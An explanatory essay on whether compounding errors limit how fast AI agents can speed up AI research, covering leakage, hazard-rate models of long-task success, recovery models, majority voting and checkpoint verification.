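# Do compounding errors limit how fast AI can speed up AI research?

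## The question and what it would mean for errors to be a brake

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. AI companies now give much of this work to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that write code, start experiments and read the results with little supervision. Better agents could help build still better ones, so some researchers expect progress to become self-reinforcing. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to 1964, when the early computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow the first smarter-than-human machine. But agents make mistakes, and a long research project offers many chances to make one. How much do those mistakes slow this progress?

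Suppose a company gives an agent one week to improve how it trains a small language model to answer mathematics questions. On Monday morning the agent collects several thousand questions and randomly assigns most to a training set and the rest to a test set. It overlooks that many questions appear in two or three wordings, so some test questions are rewordings of training questions, and a model can score well on them by remembering instead of reasoning. From Tuesday the agent compares forty variants of the training method. Every run finishes and the charts show no sign of a problem, but the variant that memorises best now scores highest, and the agent recommends it on Friday. A few lines of code could have fixed the error on Monday afternoon, but fixing it on Friday requires forty new runs. If nobody notices the error, the company uses the variant in a much larger training run, where it produces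 no improvement.

Researchers call this kind of mistake leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* describes it as a long-recognised leading cause of errors in applied machine learning and sorts it into eight types. The week-long assignment is also plausible. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days to answer them, and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing.

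### Where an error shows and where it hides

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an attempt to list every task in AI R&D, divides the research cycle into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running, analysing, and communicating findings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) emphasises a further step, putting a successful idea into the training run of one of the company's main models. OpenAI says capabilities advance "when all the steps go right together", and that a failure at any step can limit the whole cycle.

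A badly chosen research question is hard to notice. A team can spend months lowering a model's error on a standard test and then find that users do not think the model is any better. Mistakes in experimental design are nearly as hard to notice. If the new method gets ten rounds of tuning and the old one gets only one, the comparison is worthless, even though the results look normal. A colleague who reads the plan may spot this, but running the experiment will not reveal it.

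The contrast is sharpest in code. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors that crash a training job from errors that leave it running. A program that requests more memory than the chip has stops immediately, and the programmer loses minutes. If the programmer instead forgets the instruction that clears the previous round's gradients (the numbers used to adjust the model), training continues with noisy adjustments. This is why *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to working with AI agents, rates code as usually easier to check than a proof written in ordinary language, but still warns that subtle implementation errors can invalidate a conclusion.

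Faulty data are harder to detect because they don't show up in the loss, the usual measure of training progress. The loss measures how badly the model predicts its training text, and engineers watch it fall as the model learns. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a falling loss shows only that the model is fitting the text it receives, not that the data pipeline delivered the right text, so the loss curves in the Monday example would have looked normal.

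Errors can also go unnoticed in a training run that people are watching closely. In 2022, Hugging Face trained BLOOM-176B, a large language model, on 384 chips over three and a half months. Some small layers were copied across several chips, and the copies were supposed to stay identical. Because of a bug in a widely used software library, one correction reached only the first chip, and the copies drifted apart. Jiang and colleagues report that nothing crashed and the loss looked normal. The developers took ten days to find the bug, and found it only because they were investigating a different one.

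Analysis can introduce further errors, such as mistaking a chance difference between two runs for an improvement. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues warn that agents can reach falsely optimistic conclusions that their users find hard to detect. The large training run is the last test of an idea and the most expensive. If the result is disappointing, researchers can't tell from it alone whether the idea was poor, a gain at small scale vanished at large scale, or the data was wrong from the start.

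Computers generally halt at instructions they cannot execute, but they run mistaken ones to the end if they are valid. Jiang and colleagues argue that many of these quiet errors still leave early traces that can be found by looking at the right level. An automatic comparison of the copied layers would have exposed the BLOOM fault long before it showed up in the loss. How long an error stays hidden depends on which checks someone has thought to run.

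### The basic terms

A *step* is one action or decision in a long task, such as an edit, a command or an inference from a result. Splitting the questions into two sets was a step. The *per-step error rate* is the probability that a given step is wrong.

A *failure* is a task that ends with an unacceptable result, and not every error leads to one. If the agent had noticed the reworded questions on Tuesday and started again, it would have made an error but avoided a failure. The *recovery rate* is the probability that an agent catches and corrects an error before it ruins the task. Two agents with the same per-step error rate can fail at very different rates on week-long tasks if one recovers more often.

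The *time horizon* sums up such a record as the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, popularized the measure. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent runs. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person a working day. Its 80% horizon is shorter.

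A *verifier* is anything that judges whether work is correct, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a second model, or a person. A *false acceptance* occurs when a verifier passes work that is wrong. In the Monday example, the held-back questions were the verifier, and the agent's error had spoiled them, so running the test again, or on forty more variants, could not have revealed the mistake.

*Verification cost* is the labour, computing and waiting time needed to establish that work is correct. The mix varies a great deal. Reading an agent's code takes mostly labour. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) describes agents that design database systems, where verification takes largely computing and waiting time because a fair test must cover many workloads and failure conditions, so one round of improvement can take hours and a whole campaign weeks.

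What errors might brake is *research acceleration*, meaning how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than it would without it.

### Three meanings of "brake"

People who say that errors limit research acceleration may mean any of three things, and the differences matter more than the shared word suggests.

Some people who call errors a brake mean that errors put a ceiling on acceleration. Suppose a project takes people a hundred days, ten of which go on checks that no agent can yet do reliably. Even if agents did the rest instantly, the project would still take ten days, so the speed-up could never exceed tenfold. Kirgis and colleagues apply this reasoning, known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, to AI research. They argue that if bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the work that suits agents would speed up overall progress only a little.

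Others mean that errors waste a share of the work. Suppose the agents lose a quarter of their effort to mistakes and to redoing work that seemed finished. Research then moves at three quarters of the speed it would have without errors. But if the agents become ten times faster and the wasted share stays the same, research also becomes ten times faster, so long as nothing else holds it up. A constant wasted share therefore delays every milestone somewhat but does not stop growth from compounding.

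The remaining claim is that errors move the bottleneck. Code and results become easy to produce, and knowing which of them to believe and which to pursue becomes the limiting step. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) reports Jerry Tworek's argument that the bottleneck moves from generation to verification as agents get better at producing research. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. This shift alone doesn't determine how fast research can go. Checking would limit the speed of research if it stayed at the pace of human reading, but would only add some delay if it sped up along with everything else.

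Many arguments confuse these claims. A team's backlog of unreviewed agent code is evidence that the bottleneck has moved, but commentators readily cite such backlogs as proof of a ceiling. Others make the opposite mistake and treat a year of fast progress as proof that there is no toll or ceiling, when progress can be fast despite a toll, or because nobody has reached the ceiling yet.

### The two views

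Some expect friction to be a strong brake on AI self-improvement. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but argues that a runaway would need a closed loop in which each generation of models brings larger gains than the last and no efficiency is lost. Lambert expects large losses, because similar agents draw on the same stock of solutions and so repeat each other's work, and because a few people's intuition has to direct them all. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) focuses on errors. It argues that science corrects itself because the people who check a result are largely independent of those who produced it, whereas in a closed AI loop the checkers and producers share training data and blind spots. Their mistakes are *correlated errors*, which extra checkers of the same kind do not remove, and which compound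 unnoticed from one stage to the next. Lambert predicts progress closer to linear than exponential. If this view is right, output of code and experiments should also grow faster than output of finished research, and each additional agent should add less than the one before.

The opposing camp accepts the arithmetic of compounding errors, best known from a 2022 paper by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, but denies that it describes agents at work. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) calls the algebra fine but notes that it assumes errors are independent and cannot be undone. An agent that tests its work, goes back and tries again breaks the second assumption, and a better model should be better at testing and going back as well as at writing. In the resulting forecast, set out by Toner and colleagues, AI first speeds up research by perhaps 20%, then takes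 on harder tasks as it improves, until the speedup is tenfold, a hundredfold and more. Tasks that resist automation for a while are eventually automated because progress has become faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On this view, each generation of models should recover from a larger share of its errors, humans should do a shrinking share of the checking, and the acceleration of research should itself keep growing.

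The two camps disagree less about whether agents err than about what happens to checking and repair as the models improve. The disagreement is hard to settle by observation. Toner and colleagues, drawing on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, found that each side can explain away evidence against it. A sceptic may say that the tasks agents have taken over were the easiest to specify and grade, while an optimist may blame agents' failures on clumsy software tools that someone will soon fix. Slow progress would not by itself show that errors were the cause, either. In a note on the economics of self-improvement, researchers at METR (2026) list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, though they cannot rule out a rapid and extended one. Errors would make such shortages worse by wasting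 computing power and experiments, but the shortages could slow research even if agents never made a mistake.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled experiments come closest to testing the mechanism directly. An experimenter can plant an error at a known step, vary the length of the task, and count how often the agent recovers, but the tasks are usually short and artificial. Task-horizon benchmarks show how success rates fall as tasks get longer and how that changes from model to model. Their tasks tend to have clear success criteria, and Epoch AI notes that such work is far from coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code.

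Defect records from software projects track work after someone has accepted it, so they can reveal errors that reviewers missed, though shipping a program is different from testing a hypothesis. Measurements of checking time give direct evidence of whether the bottleneck has moved from doing the work to checking it, because they can show whether checking time falls as fast as agents reduce the time needed to do the work.

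Trials in which agents carry out whole research projects come closest to the case of a week's work spoiled by an error, because the agent must choose, build, run and interpret experiments alone. These trials are expensive, so there are few of them, and their results depend partly on expert judgement. Only the records of AI companies cover the real research cycle at full scale. But the companies decide what to publish, and several possible causes change at the same time. For example, OpenAI reports on how many experiments its researchers run, but adds that its available computing power has also grown significantly.

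## Probability models of success on long tasks

The simplest model of a long task assumes that the agent must get every step right. If the task has n steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p regardless of earlier steps, it succeeds with probability p^n. With p = 0.99, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 37%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calculate that at this value of p the chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps. To complete 100 steps nine times out of ten, the agent would need a p of about 0.999.

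Under the same formula, when the per-step error rate e = 1 − p is small, the probability of success falls to one half after about 0.69/e steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task an agent can complete half the time. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that length from 69 steps to 693. Compounding makes long tasks hard at any fixed error rate, but it does not set a maximum task length. If each generation of models made half as many errors per step as the last, the task length at 50% success would double each time.

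### LeCun's argument and the replies

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun (2024) used this arithmetic to argue against language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. He pictured all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. In this picture, each new token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and proposed systems that use a model of the world to search for a good sequence of actions.

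*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* adds a constant error rate to the assumptions of independence and no repair. The argument also requires every token to matter, since an error that leaves the result unchanged does not make the answer wrong. LeCun conceded to the interviewer Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence was a strong assumption, and Fridman asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

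Independence matters less than the other assumptions. If the agent cannot repair an error, its chance of getting through n steps is the product (1 − h1)(1 − h2)…(1 − hn), however strongly the steps depend on one another. Each h is a *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next unit of task length (here, one step), given no failure so far. If the hazard rate never drops below some fixed level above zero, the chance of success falls at least exponentially with task length. If the hazard rate keeps falling as the work goes on, the chance of success can decline much more slowly.

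*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that every token matters. It argues that only 5% to 10% of tokens carry much of the risk, such as those that state a fact or choose the next move in an argument, while grammar and context make the rest nearly certain. A text's chance of being correct then depends mainly on its number of key tokens, k. The paper suggests that k grows more slowly than the text, or even stops growing, so success would decline more slowly than exponentially, or level off. It acknowledges that this model is assembled from other people's findings and has not been fitted to data. Some of its evidence also fits poorly with its conclusion. If a steady 9% of tokens are key, k grows in proportion to the text's length, and success still decays exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly than if every token were key. The argument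 is also weaker for agents, because edits and commands contain a smaller share of predictable tokens than prose.

The assumption of no recovery led to a sharper dispute in the 2023 online debate *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*. A participant called Razied defended LeCun with an example from chess. A model trained only to imitate human writing may write that it has captured a queen that is still on the board. Chess books do not contain this mistake, so the model has seen no examples of how to continue from it. It carries on as if the queen were gone, which makes further errors more likely. Razied thought that fixing this would require a collection of models' mistakes and their corrections many times larger than the internet. Another participant, whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as Gwern, answered that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer, then detect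 and correct it. The chance of a wrong final answer can therefore fall as the text gets longer.

Gwern's example shows that recovery is possible, but not how often an agent recovers in the middle of a week's work. Razied's objection applied only to systems that learn purely by imitation. Developers now also train agents by reinforcement learning, which lets a model act and rewards it according to the outcome. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, includes training for long tasks as one of its six categories.

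A more formal defence of writing one token at a time is that, by the chain rule of probability, a next-token predictor can represent any distribution of texts, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains. This shows what a perfect predictor could do, but LeCun's argument was about imperfect ones.

*Faith and Fate* (2023), which LeCun's slide cites, provides the most useful correction. It analyses a calculation that applies the same operation repeatedly. Suppose each application goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong value returns to the right one with probability at most c. As the number of applications grows, the chance of being right approaches a limit of at most c/(c + ε). That bound is 80% with a 1% chance of error and a 4% chance of recovery, and zero if recovery is impossible.

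### A constant hazard and its half-life

Real tasks rarely come with a count of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it, using results on 170 tasks from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing at each stretch of work that would take a person one minute, however far into the task it is.

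Let S(t) be the probability of success on a task of length t, and T50 the 50% time horizon. Under a constant hazard, the chance of getting through two stretches of work is the product of the chances for each. A task twice as long as T50 therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5, one three times as long with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, and in general

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50).

This is the law of radioactive decay, with T50 as the agent's half-life. It gives the same probability of success whether an hour's work is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. It also implies that an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

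The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate s, which is T50 × ln(s)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is 0.32 × T50, or about a third, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on each of three equal stretches completes all three about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The 90% horizon is about a seventh of T50 and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would reach 80% on tasks of about two and a half hours and 99% on tasks of about seven minutes.

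These ratios affect how soon anyone can leave agents unsupervised. If the hazard halves, every horizon doubles, so the 50% and 80% horizons should grow at the same pace, as they did in METR's data. Ord used the seven-month doubling time METR had measured at the time to calculate that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. A shorter doubling time would shorten this delay proportionally.

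The early evidence fitted a constant hazard rate reasonably well. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The second is about a quarter of the first, while a constant hazard predicts about a third, but the difference is within the noise. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did not fit the pattern, because their success rate fell more slowly on long tasks. They succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting themselves, but noted that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same effect.

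A decent fit is also weak evidence about the mechanism, because a model without steps explains the data about as well. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* presents such a model, which treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, and has the agent succeed or fail at the task as a whole. In the simplest version of this kind of model, the probability of success on a task of length t is T50/(T50 + t), where T50 is the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

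### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ).

Here λ sets the overall level of risk and κ sets how the risk changes as the task goes on. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that is far into a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started.

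Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's estimates as between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The result changed the mind of Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Ord put the typical κ for models near 0.6 and noted that it had barely changed over the years. Newer models had improved through changes in λ, which lower the risk at every length by the same factor.

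In terms of the 50% horizon, T50, the Weibull curve is S(t) = 0.5^((t/T50)^κ). With κ = 0.6, the chance of success on a task twice as long as T50 is 0.5^(2^0.6), or about 35%, compared with 25% under a constant hazard (κ = 1). The 80% horizon, where (t/T50)^0.6 = 0.32, is about 15% of T50 instead of 32%. For a given T50, a lower κ therefore raises the success rate on tasks longer than T50 and lowers it on shorter ones. The following figures are for a 50% horizon of eight hours.

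| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 16 hours | Success at 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2 h 35 min | 7 min | 25% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 (typical agent) | 1 h 13 min | 25 s | 35% | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 (people) | 22 min | 0.3 s | 41% | 20% |
| Difficulty rating, T50/(T50 + t) | 2 h | 5 min | 33% | 9% |

The 0.3-second figure is too uncertain to take literally. The curves agree fairly well near the 50% horizon, where the data are most informative, but diverge at the ends. Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's own two-parameter curve, which fitted slightly better. As Ord points out, the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's, and the data cannot show which is right. This is unsurprising because only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours (METR 2026). Ord calls the 99%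 horizons "deeply uncertain", though much useful work needs that level of reliability. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether there is a general theory that predicts reliability on long tasks.

### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

A κ below 1 can arise even if agents never settle into a task or catch their mistakes as they go. Mixing easy tasks with hard ones is enough to produce it, and METR's tasks of the same length are not equally hard, as *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* stresses.

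Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is one hour on half the tasks (the hard ones) and sixteen hours on the other half (the easy ones). On three-hour tasks it succeeds at 12.5% of the hard ones and 88% of the easy ones, or 50% overall. If every task had the same constant hazard, that 50% would imply 25% on six-hour tasks. Instead, the agent succeeds at 1.6% of the hard ones and 77% of the easy ones, or 39% overall. Nearly all its successes on long tasks are on easy ones, so the hazard calculated from the combined curve falls steeply even though the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works.

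Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or equally from tasks on which the hazard rises. Measuring the curve more precisely would not show which explanation is correct. Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varied difficulty and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted κ was 0.53, lower than the values Hamilton found for leading models, even though the simulated agent never recovered from errors.

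Running the same task more than once can help distinguish between the explanations. In the example, two independent attempts at a three-hour task both succeed 39% of the time, as often as a single attempt at a six-hour task. Zhao shows that this match holds for every mixture of constant hazards, because two attempts expose the agent to the same total risk as one attempt at a task twice as long. Requiring two successes would be equivalent to more than doubling the task's length if the hazard fell within each task, and to less than doubling it if the hazard rose.

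Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no evidence for any model of a hazard that decreases over the course of a task. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard. Results from the newer release are less clear. Nine of the ten leading models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The test assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that long and short tasks have the same spread of difficulty. Interpreting the result as a change within a task also requires assuming that an hour-long task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data cannot confirm this, because each task comes in only one length.

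The apparent rise could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time. Difficulty does seem to rise unevenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but climbs steadily outside that range. Going from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute ones is therefore much easier for an agent than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Direct experiments avoid this problem by measuring task length in steps. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that error rates on repetitive tasks grew with length until accuracy collapsed.

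Hamilton's fit therefore gives a better forecast than the constant-hazard model for tasks like METR's, at least near the 50% horizon, but it is not evidence that agents repair their mistakes.

### Adding contamination and recovery

Studying recovery requires a model that includes it explicitly. Wang and colleagues use one with three states: sound, contaminated and failed. At each step, a sound run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to sound with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. In the earlier example of the spoiled test set, contamination began on Monday, each later step offered a chance r of noticing it, and the large training run made the failure final.

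To illustrate the model, Wang and colleagues set q at 0.03 and b at 0.05. About 11% of runs survive 100 steps with no recovery, compared with about 64% when r is 0.25, even though the agent makes new errors just as often.

The reason is that a contaminated run is in a race between repair and final failure. Failure wins with probability b/(r + b), which is certain when r is zero and one in six when r is 0.25. Over a long run, the hazard per step is therefore roughly

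q × b/(r + b),

or about 0.5% in the second case and 3% in the first. An agent that never recovered would have to cut its error rate more than fivefold to survive 100 steps as often. On this basis Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in the model depends mainly on the recovery rate. The formula shows that q still counts, and that halving it roughly halves the hazard. But recovery has more room to improve when it starts near zero.

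In this model, recovery slows the exponential decay of survival but does not stop it as long as b is above zero. The plateau in *Faith and Fate* appears because no error in that calculation is final. Whether long research projects behave more like the decay or the plateau depends on how many mistakes people can still undo when they find them. For example, a team can fix a mistake in a cheap experiment by rerunning it, but cannot recover a month of wasted computing time.

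The survival rate also overstates how often the agent succeeds, because a run can reach its last step while still contaminated, and such a run has failed at its task. With no recovery, 11% of the runs in the illustration survive but only 5% succeed. With r at 0.25, 64% survive and 58% succeed, a proportionally smaller gap, because most errors do not last long.

The model produces a rising hazard even though its probabilities are constant, because a run must become contaminated before it can fail. The hazard therefore starts at zero and climbs to a steady level. If Zhao's tentative evidence of a rising hazard holds up, this delay between contamination and failure could explain it without the agent itself getting worse as the run goes on.

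A single recovery rate is a simplification. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) splits the contaminated state in two, each with its own recovery rate, because the software that executes an agent's commands rejects a malformed command but silently runs a well-formed one with the wrong meaning. These rates are hard to estimate, since a run may succeed after an error because the agent repaired it or because the error did little harm. The paper therefore includes a check on whether the data can distinguish these cases. Models of this type also usually assume that what happens next depends only on the current state, but an agent that remembers three failed attempts may behave differently from one that has just made its first. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a similar model to logs of agents at work and tests this assumption.

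Some records of agents' work suggest that r can be very low. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step never recovered after the first error. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample excludes every run that an agent rescued, these counts show how recovery fails but not how often it succeeds.

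## When checking and repetition can cancel errors

An agent that rarely repairs its own mistakes can still contribute to reliable work if something outside it repeats or checks what it does. Early computer engineers faced the same problem, because vacuum-tube machines had thousands of parts and any of them could misfire. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956) showed that a machine can be far more reliable than its parts, provided the parts err rarely enough.

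### Von Neumann's threshold

The basic component in the lectures takes three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share. It malfunctions with probability ε. Suppose its inputs come from three copies of the same circuit, each wrong with probability η independently of the others. At least two copies are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

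If the voting component has an error rate ε of 1% and its inputs have an error rate η of 5%, the vote cuts the error rate to 1.7%. Further rounds of copying and voting bring it close to 1%. This works only while ε is below 1/6. Above that threshold, the voting components add more errors than the votes remove, and the output's error rate approaches 50%.

A circuit of this kind can never be more reliable than the single component that delivers its output. Von Neumann avoided this limit by replacing every wire with a bundle of wires meant to carry the same signal. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, another layer of components takes votes among randomly mixed wires, which pushes the bundle back towards the nearer extreme. The threshold for this design is a component error rate of about 1.07%. Below it, large enough bundles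 make failure as rare as desired. With components that err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in about three of every ten billion.

Canceling errors through repetition takes a huge number of copies at first, but relatively few more make the machine far more reliable. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 tubes would need about 14,000 copies of every component to run for eight hours between errors. A quarter more copies would make it 1,600 times as reliable. He considered this much duplication impractical with the technology of the day.

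In von Neumann's design, the components that restore the signal are as faulty as the others, so a system can work reliably without a perfect checker, as long as errors stay random. Von Neumann mixed the wires because faults could otherwise build up instead of cancelling out, and he conceded that it was unrealistic to assume a constant error rate that didn't depend on what had happened before.

### Voting on every step

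Language models can vote too. If m of them (an odd number) answer independently and each is wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong with a probability equal to the sum of

C(m, j) × e^j × (1 − e)^(m − j)

over every j from (m + 1)/2 to m, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to pick the j voters who are wrong.

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 400-step task without error about once in 3,200 attempts. If three agents vote on every step, the per-step error rate drops from 2% to 0.12%, and the task succeeds 62% of the time. Five voters raise the success rate to 97%, using 2,000 steps of work in total. Longer tasks need few extra voters, and seven are enough for 98% success on 4,000 steps. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* that the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, as long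 as the right answer leads every wrong one by a fixed margin.

Voting works only when answers can be compared, and two agents may write equally good programs that share no lines of code. The right answer must also be the most common one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that otherwise, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. The attempts included a right answer for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote picked the right answer for only about 43%.

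Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose one in twenty of the agent's errors comes from a misunderstanding shared by every copy. Adding voters can't remove these errors. They affect only 0.1% of steps, but they limit the success rate on the 400-step task to 67% at most. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculates the effect of shared errors for nine voters who are each normally wrong 20% of the time. If they err independently, their majority is wrong in 2% of cases. If shared bad evidence raises each voter's error rate to 80% in one case in ten, the majority is wrong in nearly 12%. If the bad evidence raises it to 90%, unanimous verdicts are wrong 24% of the time, twice the rate for all verdicts, so unanimity is then a reason to check the verdict.

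Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a limit for infinitely many voters. If each is right with probability p, and a common factor correlates their underlying judgements by ρ, the majority is still wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 80% and ρ at 0.6, about the average they measured between open models of different families, an infinite committee still errs 14% of the time.

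### Checkpoints

Voting doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but reliability takes much less effort if something can recognise faulty work. Suppose a verifier checks the agent's work every ten steps, and whenever it finds a fault, the agent returns to the last approved point and redoes the segment. A ten-step segment is free of errors 82% of the time, so the agent needs an average of 1.22 attempts at each. The whole task then takes about 490 steps and 49 checks, including repeats.

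The second and third columns below assume a perfect verifier. The last assumes one that passes 10% of faulty segments.

| Steps between checks | Steps per finished task | Checks per finished task | Chance the result is right with the imperfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 408 | 44% |
| 10 | 490 | 49 | 41% |
| 50 | 1,100 | 22 | 28% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 30 | 13% |
| 200 | 22,700 | 114 | 2% |
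| 400 (only at the end) | 1.3 million | 3,200 | 0.3% |

With a perfect verifier, the total number of steps, including retries, grows exponentially with the number of steps between checks but only linearly with the length of the task. A 4,000-step task takes about 4,900 steps if the work is checked every ten steps, and more than 10^38 if it is checked only at the end.

Checking more often takes more work but leaves shorter segments to redo after an error. If a check takes as much work as c steps and the per-step error rate is e, Zhao and colleagues show that the best interval is roughly √(c/e) steps when c × e is small. They tested their exact formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations on very large numbers, where the model got about 5% of steps wrong. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains came out right. With a check every four steps, the interval given by the formula, 99 of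 another 100 did, and the total work matched the prediction. The verifier was an ordinary program that computed the correct result, so the experiment confirms the formula for total work but does not show that a model could have done the checking.

At the best interval between checks, checking and redoing together add a fraction of roughly 2√(c × e) to the original work. A model with a quarter of the errors would need only half the overhead. This is the simplest form of the argument that correction can keep up. It assumes that a check takes the same effort however much work it covers, as running a test suite might. If the effort is proportional to the amount of work, as when a person reads every line, Zhao and colleagues find that longer intervals save no effort. Checking then adds the same overhead to every step, however rarely the model errs, unless people stop reading every line.

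### What an imperfect verifier lets through

The last column of the table shows the effect of false acceptance. With ten-step segments, 18% of attempts are faulty and the verifier passes a tenth of those, so about 2.2% of approved segments contain an error. The chance that all 40 are sound is 0.978^40, or 41%. Checking after every step barely improves this. For the task to come out right 90% of the time, the verifier could pass only about 1.2% of faulty segments, or about 0.12% for a task ten times as long. Checkpoints remove the exponential growth in the work required, but errors that the verifier misses still compound.

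A second verifier helps if it misses different errors from the first. If two independent verifiers each pass 10% of faulty segments, only 1% get past both, which raises success from 41% to 91%. If the second misses exactly the same errors as the first, success stays at 41%.

Many systems generate solutions until one passes a test suite. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show why this has a ceiling. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, and suppose the tests pass all right solutions and a share f of wrong ones. A solution that passes is then right with probability

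p/(p + f(1 − p)).

More attempts make it more likely that a solution passes the check, but they do not change the probability that a passing solution is right. If the check passes 10% of wrong solutions (f = 10%), that probability is 98% when four in five attempts are right, 53% when one in ten is, and 9% when one in a hundred is. So on hard problems, most solutions that pass are wrong.

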